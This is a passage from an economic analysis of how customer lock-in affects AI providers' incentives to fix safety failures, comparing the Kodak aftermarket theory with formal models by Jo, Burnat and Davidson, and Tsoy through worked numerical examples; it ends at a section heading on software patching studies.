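In the model, forcing the provider to open up can reduce the deployer's early effort. With *k* at 0.25, a rule requiring full openness would make the provider switch from Dominate to Harvest and raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period but rise from 12.9 to 14.1 in the second. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear if deployers can take their experience to a rival's model.

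### Testing the fit

Kodak's customers and today's deployers differ in several ways that affect the argument.

| Condition that makes neglect more likely | Kodak's machines | Closed AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The seller can profit from repairs by raising their price | Yes | No, because fixes come with use of the model |
| Nobody else can make the repair | Only where the independents could not get parts | Yes for the model's weights, no for filters |
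| The seller can treat old customers worse than new ones | Yes | Partly, through pinned and fine-tuned versions |
| A customer must leave completely or not at all | Mostly | No, because customers can move some of their use |
| Buyers cannot judge later problems in advance | Mostly | Yes, probably more so |

**Fixes are not sold separately.** Kodak made money on each repair, so it wanted the work and tried to keep others from getting it. An AI provider usually earns nothing from a safety fix beyond the business the fix protects. It can still raise the price of using the model, but if it charges everyone the same published price, it cannot easily charge locked-in customers more to pay for repairs. This case resembles the middle row of the earlier table, where the seller skips the fix.

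Skipping a fix also differs from overcharging in how much the provider gains. An overcharge brings in more money with every extra locked-in customer, but retraining a model costs about the same whether 300 deployers use it or 900. Suppose a provider could save $50,000 by skipping a fix but would lose 20 new customers worth $3,000 each. It should make the fix however many customers are locked in, because the $60,000 loss would exceed the saving. A provider deciding whether to run a filter on every request is closer to Kodak's position, because the filter's running cost rises with use.

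**Only the provider can freely alter a closed model.** An independent technician with the right parts could repair a Kodak copier, but outsiders can change a closed model's weights only through fine-tuning, and only as far as the provider allows. They can also add filters, but these work more as safeguards around the model than as repairs to it. Outsiders can modify models with downloadable weights themselves. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The count does not show how many make the models safer, and some may remove safeguards.

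The legal lesson of Kodak applies less neatly to AI providers. In *Aftermarket Theory in Digital Markets*, Rosenthal (2023) argues that plaintiffs could use the Kodak theory against digital platforms, with cloud computing as one example. But the companies that sued Kodak complained that it had shut them out of the repair business. A provider that is merely slow to fix its own model has not shut anyone out, so the economic worry about lock-in could be sound even where a similar lawsuit would fail.

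**Old and new customers often share one model.** If a provider leaves a failure in its main model, new customers encounter it too. Careful new buyers can therefore protect locked-in customers, provided the same failures matter to both groups. Kodak's customers had less of this protection, because a manufacturer can offer better service terms to the buyers who bargain hardest.

Pinned versions weaken the protection, because new customers may get a corrected model while older customers keep the flawed one. Customers with fine-tuned versions may be even more exposed, since the provider has little reason to show those versions to new buyers. This neglect need not be deliberate, as a provider with few safety staff may assign them to the newest model.

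**Customers who pay by use can leave gradually.** A deployer can send a tenth of its requests to another provider, or keep an existing product where it is and build the next one elsewhere. The owner of a photocopier had to keep or replace the whole machine. An AI provider may therefore start losing revenue well before any customer closes its account, although it may not know that safety was the cause.

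Partial exit may take nearly as much work as full exit, because the deployer has to rewrite its instructions and tests for the second model before it can move even one request. Companies that already use several providers have done most of this work. Companies that have reserved capacity in advance may save little by moving a few requests.

When a provider retires a model, customers get another chance to leave. They must do some of the work of switching anyway, so only the extra cost of choosing a rival should deter them. In the earlier example, the deployer would spend $600,000 to leave or $100,000 to move to the provider's next model. The extra cost of leaving is $500,000, which is still more than the $450,000 it would gain over three years. If upgrading cost $200,000, the extra cost would fall to $400,000 and the deployer would leave. The owner of a durable machine faces this choice much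 less often.

**Buyers cannot easily judge safety beforehand.** The Court thought buyers would struggle to predict the cost of maintaining a copier, though past breakdowns are at least some guide to future ones. A new AI model may have failures that its provider has not found. Some may appear only in one deployer's product, or too rarely for any reasonable amount of testing to find. Buyers could look at how quickly a provider had repaired its earlier models if providers published comparable records.

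Lower courts later read the Kodak decision narrowly, and many looked for evidence that the seller had changed its policy after customers were locked in. The distinction makes sense because a buyer can at least take a known policy into account. But a deployer can learn little from a provider's policy about failures that have not yet been discovered.

The theory therefore fits some deployers much better than others. The concern is greatest for a deployer that relies on a pinned or fine-tuned version of a closed model, has no second provider ready, and would not notice the failure or be harmed by it. The concern is much smaller for a deployer that uses the same model as new customers, can move its requests to another provider, and is visibly harmed when the model fails. An average across all of a provider's customers could easily hide this difference.

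## Models in which locked-in customers reduce safety effort

In two formal models, lock-in reduces safety effort, but for different reasons. In Arrah-Marie Jo's model of web browsers, companies have no reason to compete for users who will stay anyway. In Burnat and Davidson's model of AI, lock-in weakens monitoring and lowers the risk of penalties.

### Browser makers competing on security

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, models *n* companies that each offer a free browser. Each company earns a fixed amount *a* per user, mainly from search advertising, so the companies compete on quality, which Jo treats as security alone. A share *B* of all users are loyal and keep their browser however insecure it becomes. The rest choose between browsers, and each company's share of them equals its share of the companies' total security effort. For example, a company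 whose effort is 3 wins three-quarters of these users if its only rival's effort is 1.

Effort of *s* costs *φs*²/2, where *φ* sets the general level of costs, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If *b* is the company's own loyal users, as a share of the whole market, and *S* is total effort, its profit is

profit = *a*[*b* + (1 – *B*)*s*/*S*] – *φs*²/2

The loyal users bring in *ab* at any level of security, so extra effort pays only by attracting the others. The company stops adding effort when the revenue from a little more equals its cost:

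*a*(1 – *B*)(*S* – *s*)/*S*² = *φs*

Every company faces the same condition and chooses the same effort, which makes *S* equal to *ns*. Substituting this gives

*s* = √[(1 – *B*)(*n* – 1)*a* / (*n*²*φ*)]

If three-quarters of users are loyal, 1 – *B* is a quarter and its square root is a half, so effort is half what it would be if every user could leave. With two companies, *a* at 16 and *φ* at 1, each company's effort falls from 2 to 1. If they have equal numbers of loyal users, each company's profit rises from 6 to 7.5, because they still divide the market equally but spend less on security.

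The number of companies has a separate effect on security effort. A monopolist makes no effort in this model, because everyone needs a browser and there is only one. Effort is highest with two companies. It is 6 per cent lower with three and 13 per cent lower with four, because each company can win fewer extra users by improving its security. Companies in a market with few competitors can therefore make a fairly high effort if users can switch freely.

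### Adding new customers

Jo's market does not grow, whereas the market for AI models does. The following extension, which is not in Jo's paper, adds new users equal to a share *g* of the existing market. Suppose they choose a browser in the same way as existing users who are free to leave, and bring in the same revenue. The contested group then grows from 1 – *B* to 1 – *B* + *g*, and the same steps give

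*s* = √[(1 – *B* + *g*)(*n* – 1)*a* / (*n*²*φ*)]

| Loyal share (*B*) | New users (*g*) | Effort, compared with no lock-in and no growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 87% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

When three-quarters of users are loyal, adding new users equal to half the market raises effort to about 87 per cent of its level with neither lock-in nor growth. If nobody were locked in, the same growth would raise effort to 122 per cent of that level. At this growth rate, lock-in therefore reduces effort by 29 per cent.

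For an AI provider, *g* should include only new customers who will use the model in question. For an old pinned version, *g* may be close to zero and *B* close to one, even if the provider is growing quickly.

### Loyal users and fixed revenue

Jo's result depends heavily on the assumption that loyal users never leave. In the example, the two companies each make an effort of 1. If loyal users would abandon any browser whose security fell below 1.5, reaching that level would cost each company only 0.625 more, while its loyal users bring in 6, so both would make the extra effort. *B* is therefore better understood as the share of customers who would put up with a particular failure, which varies from one failure to another.

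*B* also covers more than switching costs. Jo points out that users may be loyal because they know little about a browser's security or the alternatives. A deployer that could switch easily but never hears about a failure would count as loyal too. Publishing failures would help in that case, but making it easier to switch would not.

A company's own loyal users, *b*, do not appear in the condition that determines its effort in the model, so a company with all the market's loyal users chooses the same level of security as a rival with none. Jo concludes that a highly dominant company makes less effort as its market share grows, but gets this result by assuming that the company has practically all the loyal users. Its rivals would reduce their effort equally under the same equation. The model therefore gives a reason for a whole market to be slow to fix failures, but not for the dominant company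 to be slower than its rivals.

The assumption of fixed revenue per user suits free browsers better than AI models, which deployers pay for. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) compares the two kinds of business. In the model, two companies face hackers who prefer larger targets, and only some customers consider security when choosing a product. If advertising funds the products, security helps a company win these informed customers, and the companies may invest more in it than is best for society. If customers pay, better security makes a popular product less risky to join, so each company gains more from cutting its price to attract customers. Both companies anticipate this price competition and invest too little in security, sometimes less than a monopolist would. This mechanism is a better fit for a flaw that lets criminals steal data than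 for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

If the provider can charge more for a safer model, lock-in may not affect safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that first invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. In an appendix, Tsoy outlines a version with several providers and switching costs, in which competition lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

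Suppose a deployer gains $300,000 a year from using the provider's model instead of its best alternative, and the fee splits this gain equally between them. A fix worth $100,000 a year to the deployer raises the gain to $400,000 and the provider's half from $150,000 to $200,000. If switching were easier, the gain before the fix might be only $100,000, and the fix would raise the provider's half from $50,000 to $100,000. In both cases, the provider earns an extra $50,000 a year from the fix.

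Tsoy's result depends on the provider investing before it agrees on the fee. If a failure is discovered halfway through a fixed-price contract, the provider cannot charge for the fix until the next negotiation. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks. Still, it gives a strong reason to doubt that Jo's result applies to large deployers that negotiate their own terms. Small deployers that pay a published price are closer to Jo's users, because their own experience of the model's safety has little effect on the price they pay.

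### Burnat and Davidson's model of AI providers

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the provider's choices come before the deployer's:

1. Regulators and buyers' purchasing rules set a minimum level of auditability, the size of penalties and the amount of independent auditing.
2. The provider chooses its *auditability*, meaning how far others can inspect and test its model, and its *mitigation*, meaning its effort to make harm less likely.
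3. The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the model and, if it does, decides how closely to monitor it.
4. If the model causes harm, evidence may come to light. Greater auditability and closer monitoring both make this more likely. The regulator penalises the provider only when it has usable evidence.

The deployer monitors because evidence may help it recover part of its loss. Burnat and Davidson call the recoverable fraction *δ* and reduce it to *δ*/(1 + *s*), where *s* now stands for the switching cost. If a deployer could recover all of a $100,000 loss when switching is free, it could recover $50,000 when *s* is 1 and $10,000 when *s* is 9. A locked-in deployer gains less from finding evidence, so it spends less on looking for it.

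The provider offers only the minimum required auditability, because more openness would cost money and help the regulator find evidence against it. It has two reasons to put effort into mitigation. Fewer harmful incidents mean fewer penalties, and a deployer that expects less harm monitors less, which makes evidence of the remaining harm harder to find. Burnat and Davidson call it *proxy compliance* when a provider meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

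In their worked example, the chance of harm without mitigation is 0.6, minimum auditability is 0.2 and the model's other constants are all 1. The deployer's monitoring *m* and the provider's mitigation *e* then satisfy

*m* = (0.6 – *e*) × exp(–0.2 – *m*) / (1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 – exp(–0.2 – *m*) / (1 + *m*) + *Δ*

Here exp is the exponential function and *Δ* is the strength of independent auditing. Mitigation cannot go above 0.6, because at that point no harm is left to prevent. The first three rows of the table are Burnat and Davidson's results, and the last two come from solving their equations for other values.

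| Switching cost (*s*) | Independent audit (*Δ*) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring, raises mitigation from 0.23 to 0.33, and lowers expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding an independent audit removes the remaining harm, so the deployer has nothing left to find and stops monitoring.

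Lock-in accounts for only part of the expected harm, which is still 0.21 when switching is free and would be 0.42 if the deployer were so locked in that it did no monitoring. A fairly weak audit of 0.2 reduces harm slightly more than free switching does, even with the deployer's switching cost still at 9.

The third row also makes lower switching costs look more useful than they are. An audit strength of about 0.42 is enough to remove all harm at any level of lock-in, so the audit in that row would have removed it even with *s* at 9. That audit is also very strong, since its strength of 1 exposes the provider to as much extra risk of penalties as if every harmful incident were certain to produce evidence.

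### The policy results

Audits work well in the model because they produce evidence that does not depend on the deployer. Burnat and Davidson prove that a strong enough independent audit gives the provider an incentive to do the socially optimal amount of mitigation, however locked in its customers are. They also warn that an audit can become a ritual in which both auditor and provider benefit from appearing rigorous. In the model, such an audit would add little to *Δ*, whatever the formal rules required.

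Making switching easier works more indirectly, by giving deployers a reason to monitor. Burnat and Davidson expect this to help most where deployers suffer much of the harm themselves and can detect it well. However, deployers also spend more on monitoring. In the worked example, cutting *s* from 9 to 1 lowers expected harm by 0.10 and raises the combined cost of monitoring and mitigation by about 0.03, so society still gains. Society could lose if extra monitoring were expensive and did little to increase mitigation.

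Mandatory incident reporting and liability for harm also raise the provider's expected penalties. Incident reporting gives regulators another source of evidence, but its effect depends on how many usable reports they receive and whether they act on them. Liability tied directly to harm gives the provider a reason to prevent harm even when the regulator has little other evidence. In the worked example, either policy increases mitigation as much as an independent audit that adds the same expected penalty. Existing laws only partly match these policies.

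### Objections to the model

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the provider loses no sales when its AI system harms people. The deployer can see how much mitigation the provider has done before deciding whether to adopt the system, but adopts it whenever auditability reaches the required minimum. The threat of exit, central to Jo's model, appears here only as something that might help a deployer win compensation. The two models therefore describe separate effects, and evidence for one would not confirm the other.

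In Burnat and Davidson's model, a provider that faces no penalties or other liability does no mitigation, whether switching is free or prohibitively expensive. The model therefore poorly describes a company that repairs failures to keep customers or avoid bad publicity. It is more useful for estimating the added effect of lock-in where regulators already penalise providers but rely on deployers for evidence.

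The link between switching costs and monitoring is also questionable. A deployer with a clear contractual right to compensation might not need to threaten to leave. More importantly, the model ignores other reasons to monitor. A bank might check a chatbot's answers so that it can block the bad ones before customers see them, and it might check more carefully if it can't replace the chatbot. If most monitoring is of this kind, lock-in would reduce it much less than the formula implies, and might even increase it.

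Burnat and Davidson also take the switching cost as given. In the model by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, the switching cost grows as the deployer gains experience with the provider's model, and it depends partly on what the provider charges. If the two ideas were combined, a provider would have another reason to encourage dependence, because a more dependent deployer would look for less evidence against the provider. Monitoring could complicate this, since a deployer also gains experience with a model by studying its failures.

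The model has one provider and one round of decisions, so it leaves out competition and the reputation a provider builds over time. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that reputation could strengthen enforcement or instead entrench symbolic compliance. They also call their numbers illustrative and did not base the switching costs of 9 and 1 on data, so the 27 per cent fall in harm is not a forecast for any real market.

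### What changes after release

The provider in Burnat and Davidson's model chooses its mitigation before the deployer adopts the AI model. A safety fix comes later, after the deployer has built its product and someone has discovered a failure the provider may not have expected.

The model assumes that both companies know the risk from the start, but in practice a provider may learn about a failure only because a deployer reports it. If locked-in deployers monitor less, their provider may leave some failures unrepaired because it does not know about them. Better reporting could solve that problem even if the provider's incentives stayed the same.

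Once the provider knows about a failure, its decision depends on how likely it thinks a penalty is. Suppose the failure has a 40 per cent chance of causing serious harm in the next year, the penalty would be $10 million and a fix costs $900,000. The table uses the worked example's chances that evidence comes to light, which are about 21 per cent when *s* is 9 and 26 per cent when *s* is 1.

| Situation | Chance of evidence if harm occurs | Expected penalty without a fix | Does a $900,000 fix pay? |
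|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost | 21% | $840,000 | No |
| Low switching cost | 26% | $1,040,000 | Yes |
| Regulator already has a full record of the failure | 100% | $4,000,000 | Yes |

If the regulator already has full evidence of the failure, for example because a journalist or outside researcher documented it thoroughly, the deployer's switching cost no longer affects the decision. By this reasoning, lock-in should delay repairs most when few people outside the provider know about a failure, and much less when the failure is already public, provided that regulators are willing to act.

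Slow adoption reduces the value of a fix to the provider. If deployers who account for half of the model's use stay on the flawed version, the fix prevents only about half the harm. In the case with a low switching cost, it would then save the provider about $520,000 in expected penalties, less than the $900,000 it costs. A filter that reached every deployer at once might still be worthwhile, even if it were less thorough than retraining.

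Jo's model does not represent how long a fix takes. Companies choose their effort once, at the same time as their rivals, and users then respond. The empirical part of the paper measures effort by patch time, which is much closer to a safety fix, but the model cannot show how many days a given amount of lock-in would add to patch time. A company may also lose contested customers gradually as news of an unfixed flaw spreads, and could judge that it has time to wait.

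### How researchers could test the effect

Besides less monitoring and mitigation where lock-in is stronger, Burnat and Davidson predict that formal compliance can look unchanged while outcomes get worse. They propose three ways to study these effects:

- **Changes in purchasing rules.** If similar sectors adopt stricter requirements for AI systems at different times, researchers could compare how outcomes change in each sector before and after.
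- **Migrations and rules that ease switching.** Researchers could see whether deployers monitor more, and providers repair more, once customers find it easier to leave.
- **New rights of access for outsiders.** If regulators or independent evaluators gain access to a model, the gap between the provider's reported results and independent ones should shrink.

Possible measures of monitoring include how often a deployer tests the model and how much it spends on trying to provoke failures. Burnat and Davidson suggest measuring mitigation by patching and retraining effort, the number of safety engineers, repairs after incidents and independently measured improvements. Their possible settings include AI in medical devices, credit scoring and public-sector hiring. They warn that some sectors may have more capable regulators than others, which could distort a comparison, as could the differences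 in underlying risk mentioned earlier.

Shared models also complicate the first two designs. If a new rule makes it easier for hospitals to change provider while banks remain locked in, the provider may respond by repairing the model that both use. Banks would then benefit too, and a comparison of hospitals with banks would show no difference in repairs even though the rule had worked. Researchers could avoid this by comparing providers whose customers are locked in to different degrees, or by studying fine-tuned versions that serve only one sector. They could also compare how closely hospitals and banks monitor the model, since each deployer decides that for itself.

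The third design could help distinguish the two models. If independent evaluators reported only to a regulator, and customers learned nothing new, Burnat and Davidson would expect the provider to mitigate more, while Jo's model gives no reason to expect a change. If evaluators published their results instead, customers could also respond, and an increase in repairs would be consistent with either model.

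## Models in which a large or dependent customer base raises safety effort

Lock-in weakens safety effort in the models of Jo and of Burnat and Davidson. In other models, a provider has more reason to invest in safety as its number of customers grows, or still has reason to invest when customers cannot easily leave.

### Repairs that cost the same for any number of customers

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a software company that can release a product early, with more bugs, and repair it afterwards. Writing a patch takes the same work however many customers install it, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. The company therefore has more reason to release early and patch later in a larger market.

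A larger customer base can make a software fix more profitable because the fix only has to be developed once. Suppose it costs $2 million to develop and makes each customer willing to pay $5,000 more. With 100 customers it brings in $500,000, which doesn't cover the development cost, but with 1,000 it brings in $5 million. If a manufacturer had to spend $6,000 per machine replacing a faulty part for the same $5,000 gain, it would lose $1,000 on each machine, however many it had sold. In Arora and colleagues' model, market size doesn't affect the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, their software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

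The working-paper version (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) adds a second company. The company whose product offers customers more value then enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company also spends more on patching.

In the economic model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This conclusion applies better to a word processor than to an AI model that might injure someone before the provider patches it.

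Retraining a model is much like writing a patch in this respect, but most AI providers run their models on their own computers. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) extends this kind of analysis to software hosted by its seller. In that analysis, the seller bears more of the cost of defects than it would if customers ran the software themselves, yet it releases the software earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller share of them. Making a provider bear more of the cost of failures may therefore not be enough to make it repair more of them.

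August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, report that sales in the 2006 model depend on when the company releases the product and how much it patches. Because patching affects sales, an extra customer strengthens the incentive to patch. A customer who will pay the same with or without the fix does not strengthen it in this way. It seems to follow, though Arora and colleagues did not model it, that selling first and fixing later is riskier when customers become locked in after the sale but before the fix. A larger market encourages early release, and lock-in then reduces the pressure to make repairs.

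### A hundred deployers, seventy of them locked in

Suppose a provider has 100 deployers, each worth $3 million in revenue over three years, and 70 of them are locked in. If the other 30 would all leave over an unfixed failure, the provider could lose $90 million in revenue, so a $2 million fix is worth making.

The table varies the cost of the fix, the share of contested customers who would leave and the number of customers locked in. Fractions of a customer are averages, so a 60 per cent chance of losing one deployer counts as 0.6.

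| Deployers locked in | Contested customers who would leave | Cost of the fix | Revenue at risk | Revenue at risk with no lock-in | Does lock-in change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | All | $2 million | $90 million | $300 million | No, the fix pays either way |
| 70 | 10% | $2 million | $9 million | $30 million | No, the fix pays either way |
| 70 | 10% | $20 million | $9 million | $30 million | Yes |
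| 70 | All | $120 million | $90 million | $300 million | Yes |
| 70 | 2% | $2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million | Yes |
| 70 | 0.5% | $2 million | $450,000 | $1.5 million | No, the fix never pays |
| 98 | 10% | $2 million | $600,000 | $30 million | Yes |

When 70 per cent of customers are locked in, the revenue at risk is 30 per cent of what it would be without lock-in. Lock-in changes the provider's decision only if the fix costs more than the revenue at risk with lock-in but less than the revenue at risk without it. This happens when the fix is expensive or when few contested customers care about the failure. In the last row, lock-in is so widespread that even an inexpensive fix for a moderately unpopular failure costs more than the revenue it would protect. If the provider keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, the $9 million in the second row becomes $3.6 million, which still covers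 a $2 million fix.

The incentive to repair depends here on the number of contested customers, not their share of the total. If the provider signed up another 100 deployers, all locked in, the locked-in share would rise from 70 to 85 per cent, but the same $90 million would be at risk. A provider with 1,000 deployers, 90 per cent of them locked in, has 100 contested customers and could lose $300 million. A smaller rival with 50 deployers, all free to leave, could lose only $150 million. The larger provider may therefore repair more, even though most of its customers are locked in. Comparing large and small providers without counting contested customers could easily make lock-in appear to improve safety.

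All of this assumes that the failure affects every deployer, and not just those on an old pinned version.

### What locked-in customers still contribute

Customers who cannot leave may still help a provider find failures. In August and Niculescu's model, the number of bugs found each month depends on how many remain and how many users report problems. If each reporting deployer raises the monthly discovery rate by 0.2 percentage points, 100 of them would find half of an AI model's hidden failures in about three and a half months. If only the 30 contested deployers reported problems, finding half would take almost a year.

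Burnat and Davidson argue that locked-in deployers monitor less, which would point towards the slower case. Automatic reporting would weaken that link because it needs little effort from the customer. August and Niculescu cite a figure of 2.5 million crash reports a day for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Harmful answers are harder to collect this way because a chatbot doesn't crash when it gives dangerous medical advice.

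August and Niculescu also assume that a company loses goodwill because of bugs, at a rate proportional to the number of bugs times the number of users. A failure found soon after release does little damage because few people have encountered it, while one that survives until the product is popular does much more. Locked-in customers can add to the loss by complaining in public, which may put off buyers who haven't chosen yet.

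A large customer base can also attract attackers, as in de Cornière and Taylor's model, where each successful attack costs the company money directly. Suppose customers never move and prices never change. The company's most profitable level of protection, measured as the share of its vulnerabilities that it fixes, is then

protection = *dn* / (1 + *dn*)

where *n* is the company's share of all customers and *d* is higher when breaches cost the company more or protection costs less. With *d* at 1, a company with half the customers fixes a third of its vulnerabilities, and a company with all of them fixes half. De Cornière and Taylor let customers choose between companies, so this is only a piece of their model. It does show that a wholly locked-in customer base can increase security effort if the company itself pays for failures.

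### Tsoy's model of negotiated fees

Tsoy's model, in which only the deployers pay for accidents, removes that last condition.

Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to someone asking about the terms for cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation would suffer. Events in the model happen in this order:

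1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each deployer decides how much extra safety training to do on its own data.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

For a subscription, the negotiated fee is

fee = running cost + *φ*(*G* – *C*)

Here *G* is the deployer's gain from a perfectly trained model, compared with its best alternative. *C* is the deployer's cost from accidents and from its own safety training. The provider's bargaining power, *φ*, is the share of the net gain that it captures. Safety training by the provider reduces *C*, so the deployer will pay a higher fee. The provider earns *φ* dollars for every dollar it saves each deployer, so its investment rises with both its bargaining power and its number of customers.

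The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to a made-up case with ten deployers. The provider and deployers pay the same price for each unit of training, but the provider's training suits any one deployer's work less well. The provider's training level is *n*, counting the model's original safety as 1. If a deployer adds *k*, its total safety is √*n* + *k*. Each deployer wants a total of at least 4.

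| Provider's bargaining power (*φ*) | Provider's spending | Each deployer's spending | Total safety | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 20.25 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 1 | 17.57 | 0 | 4.31 | 17.57 |

As the provider's bargaining power rises, the provider takes over safety training that the deployers would otherwise do. Until the deployers have stopped training altogether, the provider's extra effort saves money but doesn't prevent any more accidents. Stronger bargaining power therefore makes the final product safer only if deployers are doing no safety training of their own, perhaps because they cannot retrain a closed model. A researcher who measured only the provider's spending could not tell whether the product had become safer.

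The second row also shows how a provider can invest too little. Raising its spending from 5.25 to 15 would cost the provider 9.75 and save the ten deployers a total of 15. With half the bargaining power, the provider would collect only 7.5 in higher fees, so it stops at 5.25. The extra spending would make the provider and deployers better off as a group, and the deployers could afford to cover the provider's 2.25 shortfall. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because each deployer negotiates separately and nothing in those negotiations makes the group pay for training that benefits them all.

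Usage-based fees make the problem worse. A higher price per request discourages the deployer from using the model, so the deployer loses more than the provider gains. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more under subscriptions. If the ten deployers' products are moderately similar, usage-based fees would cut the provider's spending in the second row from 5.25 to about 3.1.

Competition pushes deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer service can win customers from rivals. But competition also reduces the profits that pay for safety work, and in some cases total investment falls.

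### Rival providers and switching costs

With only one provider, a deployer's only alternative is to do without AI. In Tsoy's appendix on rival providers, providers and deployers first pair up, perhaps at random. Each deployer can then threaten, when negotiating, to switch to another provider, which would accept a fee that just covers its costs.

If deployers could easily carry out their threat to switch to a rival, competition would push every provider's fees down to cost and leave nothing to pay for earlier safety work. Tsoy suggests that switching may be hard because the deployer has built systems around one provider's model, or because the rival lacks the computing capacity to take on another customer.

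In the fee formula, a better alternative lowers *G* but doesn't change *C*, the only part that the provider's safety training can affect. The provider collects a lower fee but earns as much as before from each extra bit of training, which is why Tsoy finds that rivals don't affect safety investment. By the same reasoning, higher switching costs would raise fees but leave investment unchanged.

The conclusion has limits even within the model, because fees can fall low enough to make the whole business unprofitable. In the second row of the table, the provider breaks even when *G* is about 6.55. It spends the same 5.25 on safety whether *G* is 10 or 7, but at 6 it would not enter the market. Lock-in could then support safety investment by keeping a provider in business, though it could equally keep a careless provider in business.

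The argument also appears to hold the number of customers fixed. If a second provider took five of the ten deployers, the same training would let the first charge higher fees to only five customers. Under Tsoy's formula, its spending would fall from 5.25 to about 0.6. The deployers in this example would make up the shortfall themselves, at greater total cost. Tsoy's appendix does not cover such a case, so it supports the claim that rivals make no difference less well than the narrower claim about fees.

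Models with downloadable weights give deployers another alternative and lower *G* in the same way. A deployer that switched to one would do its own safety training, with no provider to spread the cost over many customers. Tsoy expects total safety investment to generally be lower in that case.

### From lock-in to bargaining power

In Tsoy's model, bargaining power raises a provider's safety investment, but Tsoy treats that power as given and does not connect it to switching costs. The result suggests that lock-in makes models safer only if we also infer that lock-in gives a provider more bargaining power.

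Two papers offer some indirect support for the inference. Hopkins and colleagues describe how dependence on a few large providers reduces deployers' choice of supplier and their ability to negotiate terms of service. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving more usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year, and infers that customers pay a premium partly to avoid the cost of migrating.

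Switching costs can raise a provider's fee by increasing the deployer's net gain from staying or by increasing the provider's share of that gain. Suppose the net gain is $400,000 and the provider takes half, or $200,000. Higher switching costs could raise the fee to $300,000 either by raising the gain to $600,000 or by raising the provider's share to three-quarters. A fix worth $100,000 to the deployer would bring the provider $50,000 in the first case, the same as before, and $75,000 in the second, so only the larger share gives the provider more reason to invest. Evidence that locked-in customers pay more therefore doesn't show whether lock-in encourages safety. Researchers would need to measure how much a provider's fees rise when its model becomes safer, and whether they rise more for customers who are more locked in.

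### Why the models disagree

The models make different assumptions about what a safer product earns.

| Model | Who bears the harm? | Can revenue per customer rise with safety? | Can customers see how safe the product is? | Effect of lock-in on safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | Users | No | Yes, if they are free to switch | Lowers it |
| Burnat and Davidson | Deployers, with penalties for the provider | No | Yes, but it does not affect adoption | Lowers it |
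| Tsoy | Deployers | Yes | Yes | None, unless it changes bargaining power |

In Tsoy's model, the provider can charge only for preventing harm that the deployer itself would suffer. If a failure costs a deployer $100,000 a year and does $2 million of harm to other people, a provider with half the bargaining power can charge only $50,000 more for fixing it. If the fee reflected all the harm, the provider could charge over $1 million more. Moving existing liability from deployers to the provider doesn't change safety investment in the model, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability for harm that neither company currently pays for can increase investment if safety training can prevent most of that harm.

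Of these three analyses, only Tsoy's has a provider that can charge more for a safer model. In Jo's, a loyal user brings in no more revenue when security improves, and in Burnat and Davidson's, the provider earns a fixed amount from each adoption.

Companies that can charge for safety may still invest too little in it. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, companies that compete on price underinvest in security most when breaches cause customers large losses. When companies earn their revenue from advertising, larger losses lead them to invest more, because more of the informed customers choose the safer product.

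A provider's incentive to make a model safer depends partly on whether customers can see the improvement. In Tsoy's model, deployers know how much training the provider has done before they agree on a fee. Suppose 20 deployers would each gain $100,000 from a $600,000 fix, and the provider can collect half of that gain from each deployer who recognises the improvement. At least 12 must recognise it for the provider to recover its cost. The provider would therefore have a commercial reason to publish test results that customers trust.

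One provider may have customers of every kind. In the earlier example of 100 deployers, if only 2 per cent of contested customers would leave over a failure, departures put $1.8 million at risk, slightly too little to justify the $2 million fix. But ten of the 70 locked-in deployers might be large companies that negotiate their own fees and each lose $100,000 a year to the failure. If the provider can collect half of that saving for three years, the fix brings in another $1.5 million and is worth making. If these companies' current contracts fix the price for the next two years, the fix brings in only $500,000 from them, leaving the provider a net gain of just $300,000.

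## Studies of software patching: competition, dominance and disclosure

The formal models give conflicting results on lock-in, and the closest measurements of repair are patch times for security flaws in ordinary software. A software maker, like the provider of a closed AI model, often learns of a flaw after release, is usually the only one who can properly fix it, and chooses how soon to do so while customers keep using the product.

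Companies rarely publish the date they learned of a flaw. Researchers can often get it from programmes such as the Zero Day Initiative, which buy details of flaws from independent experts, pass them to the software maker and later publish the timeline.

### Estimating the chance of a patch

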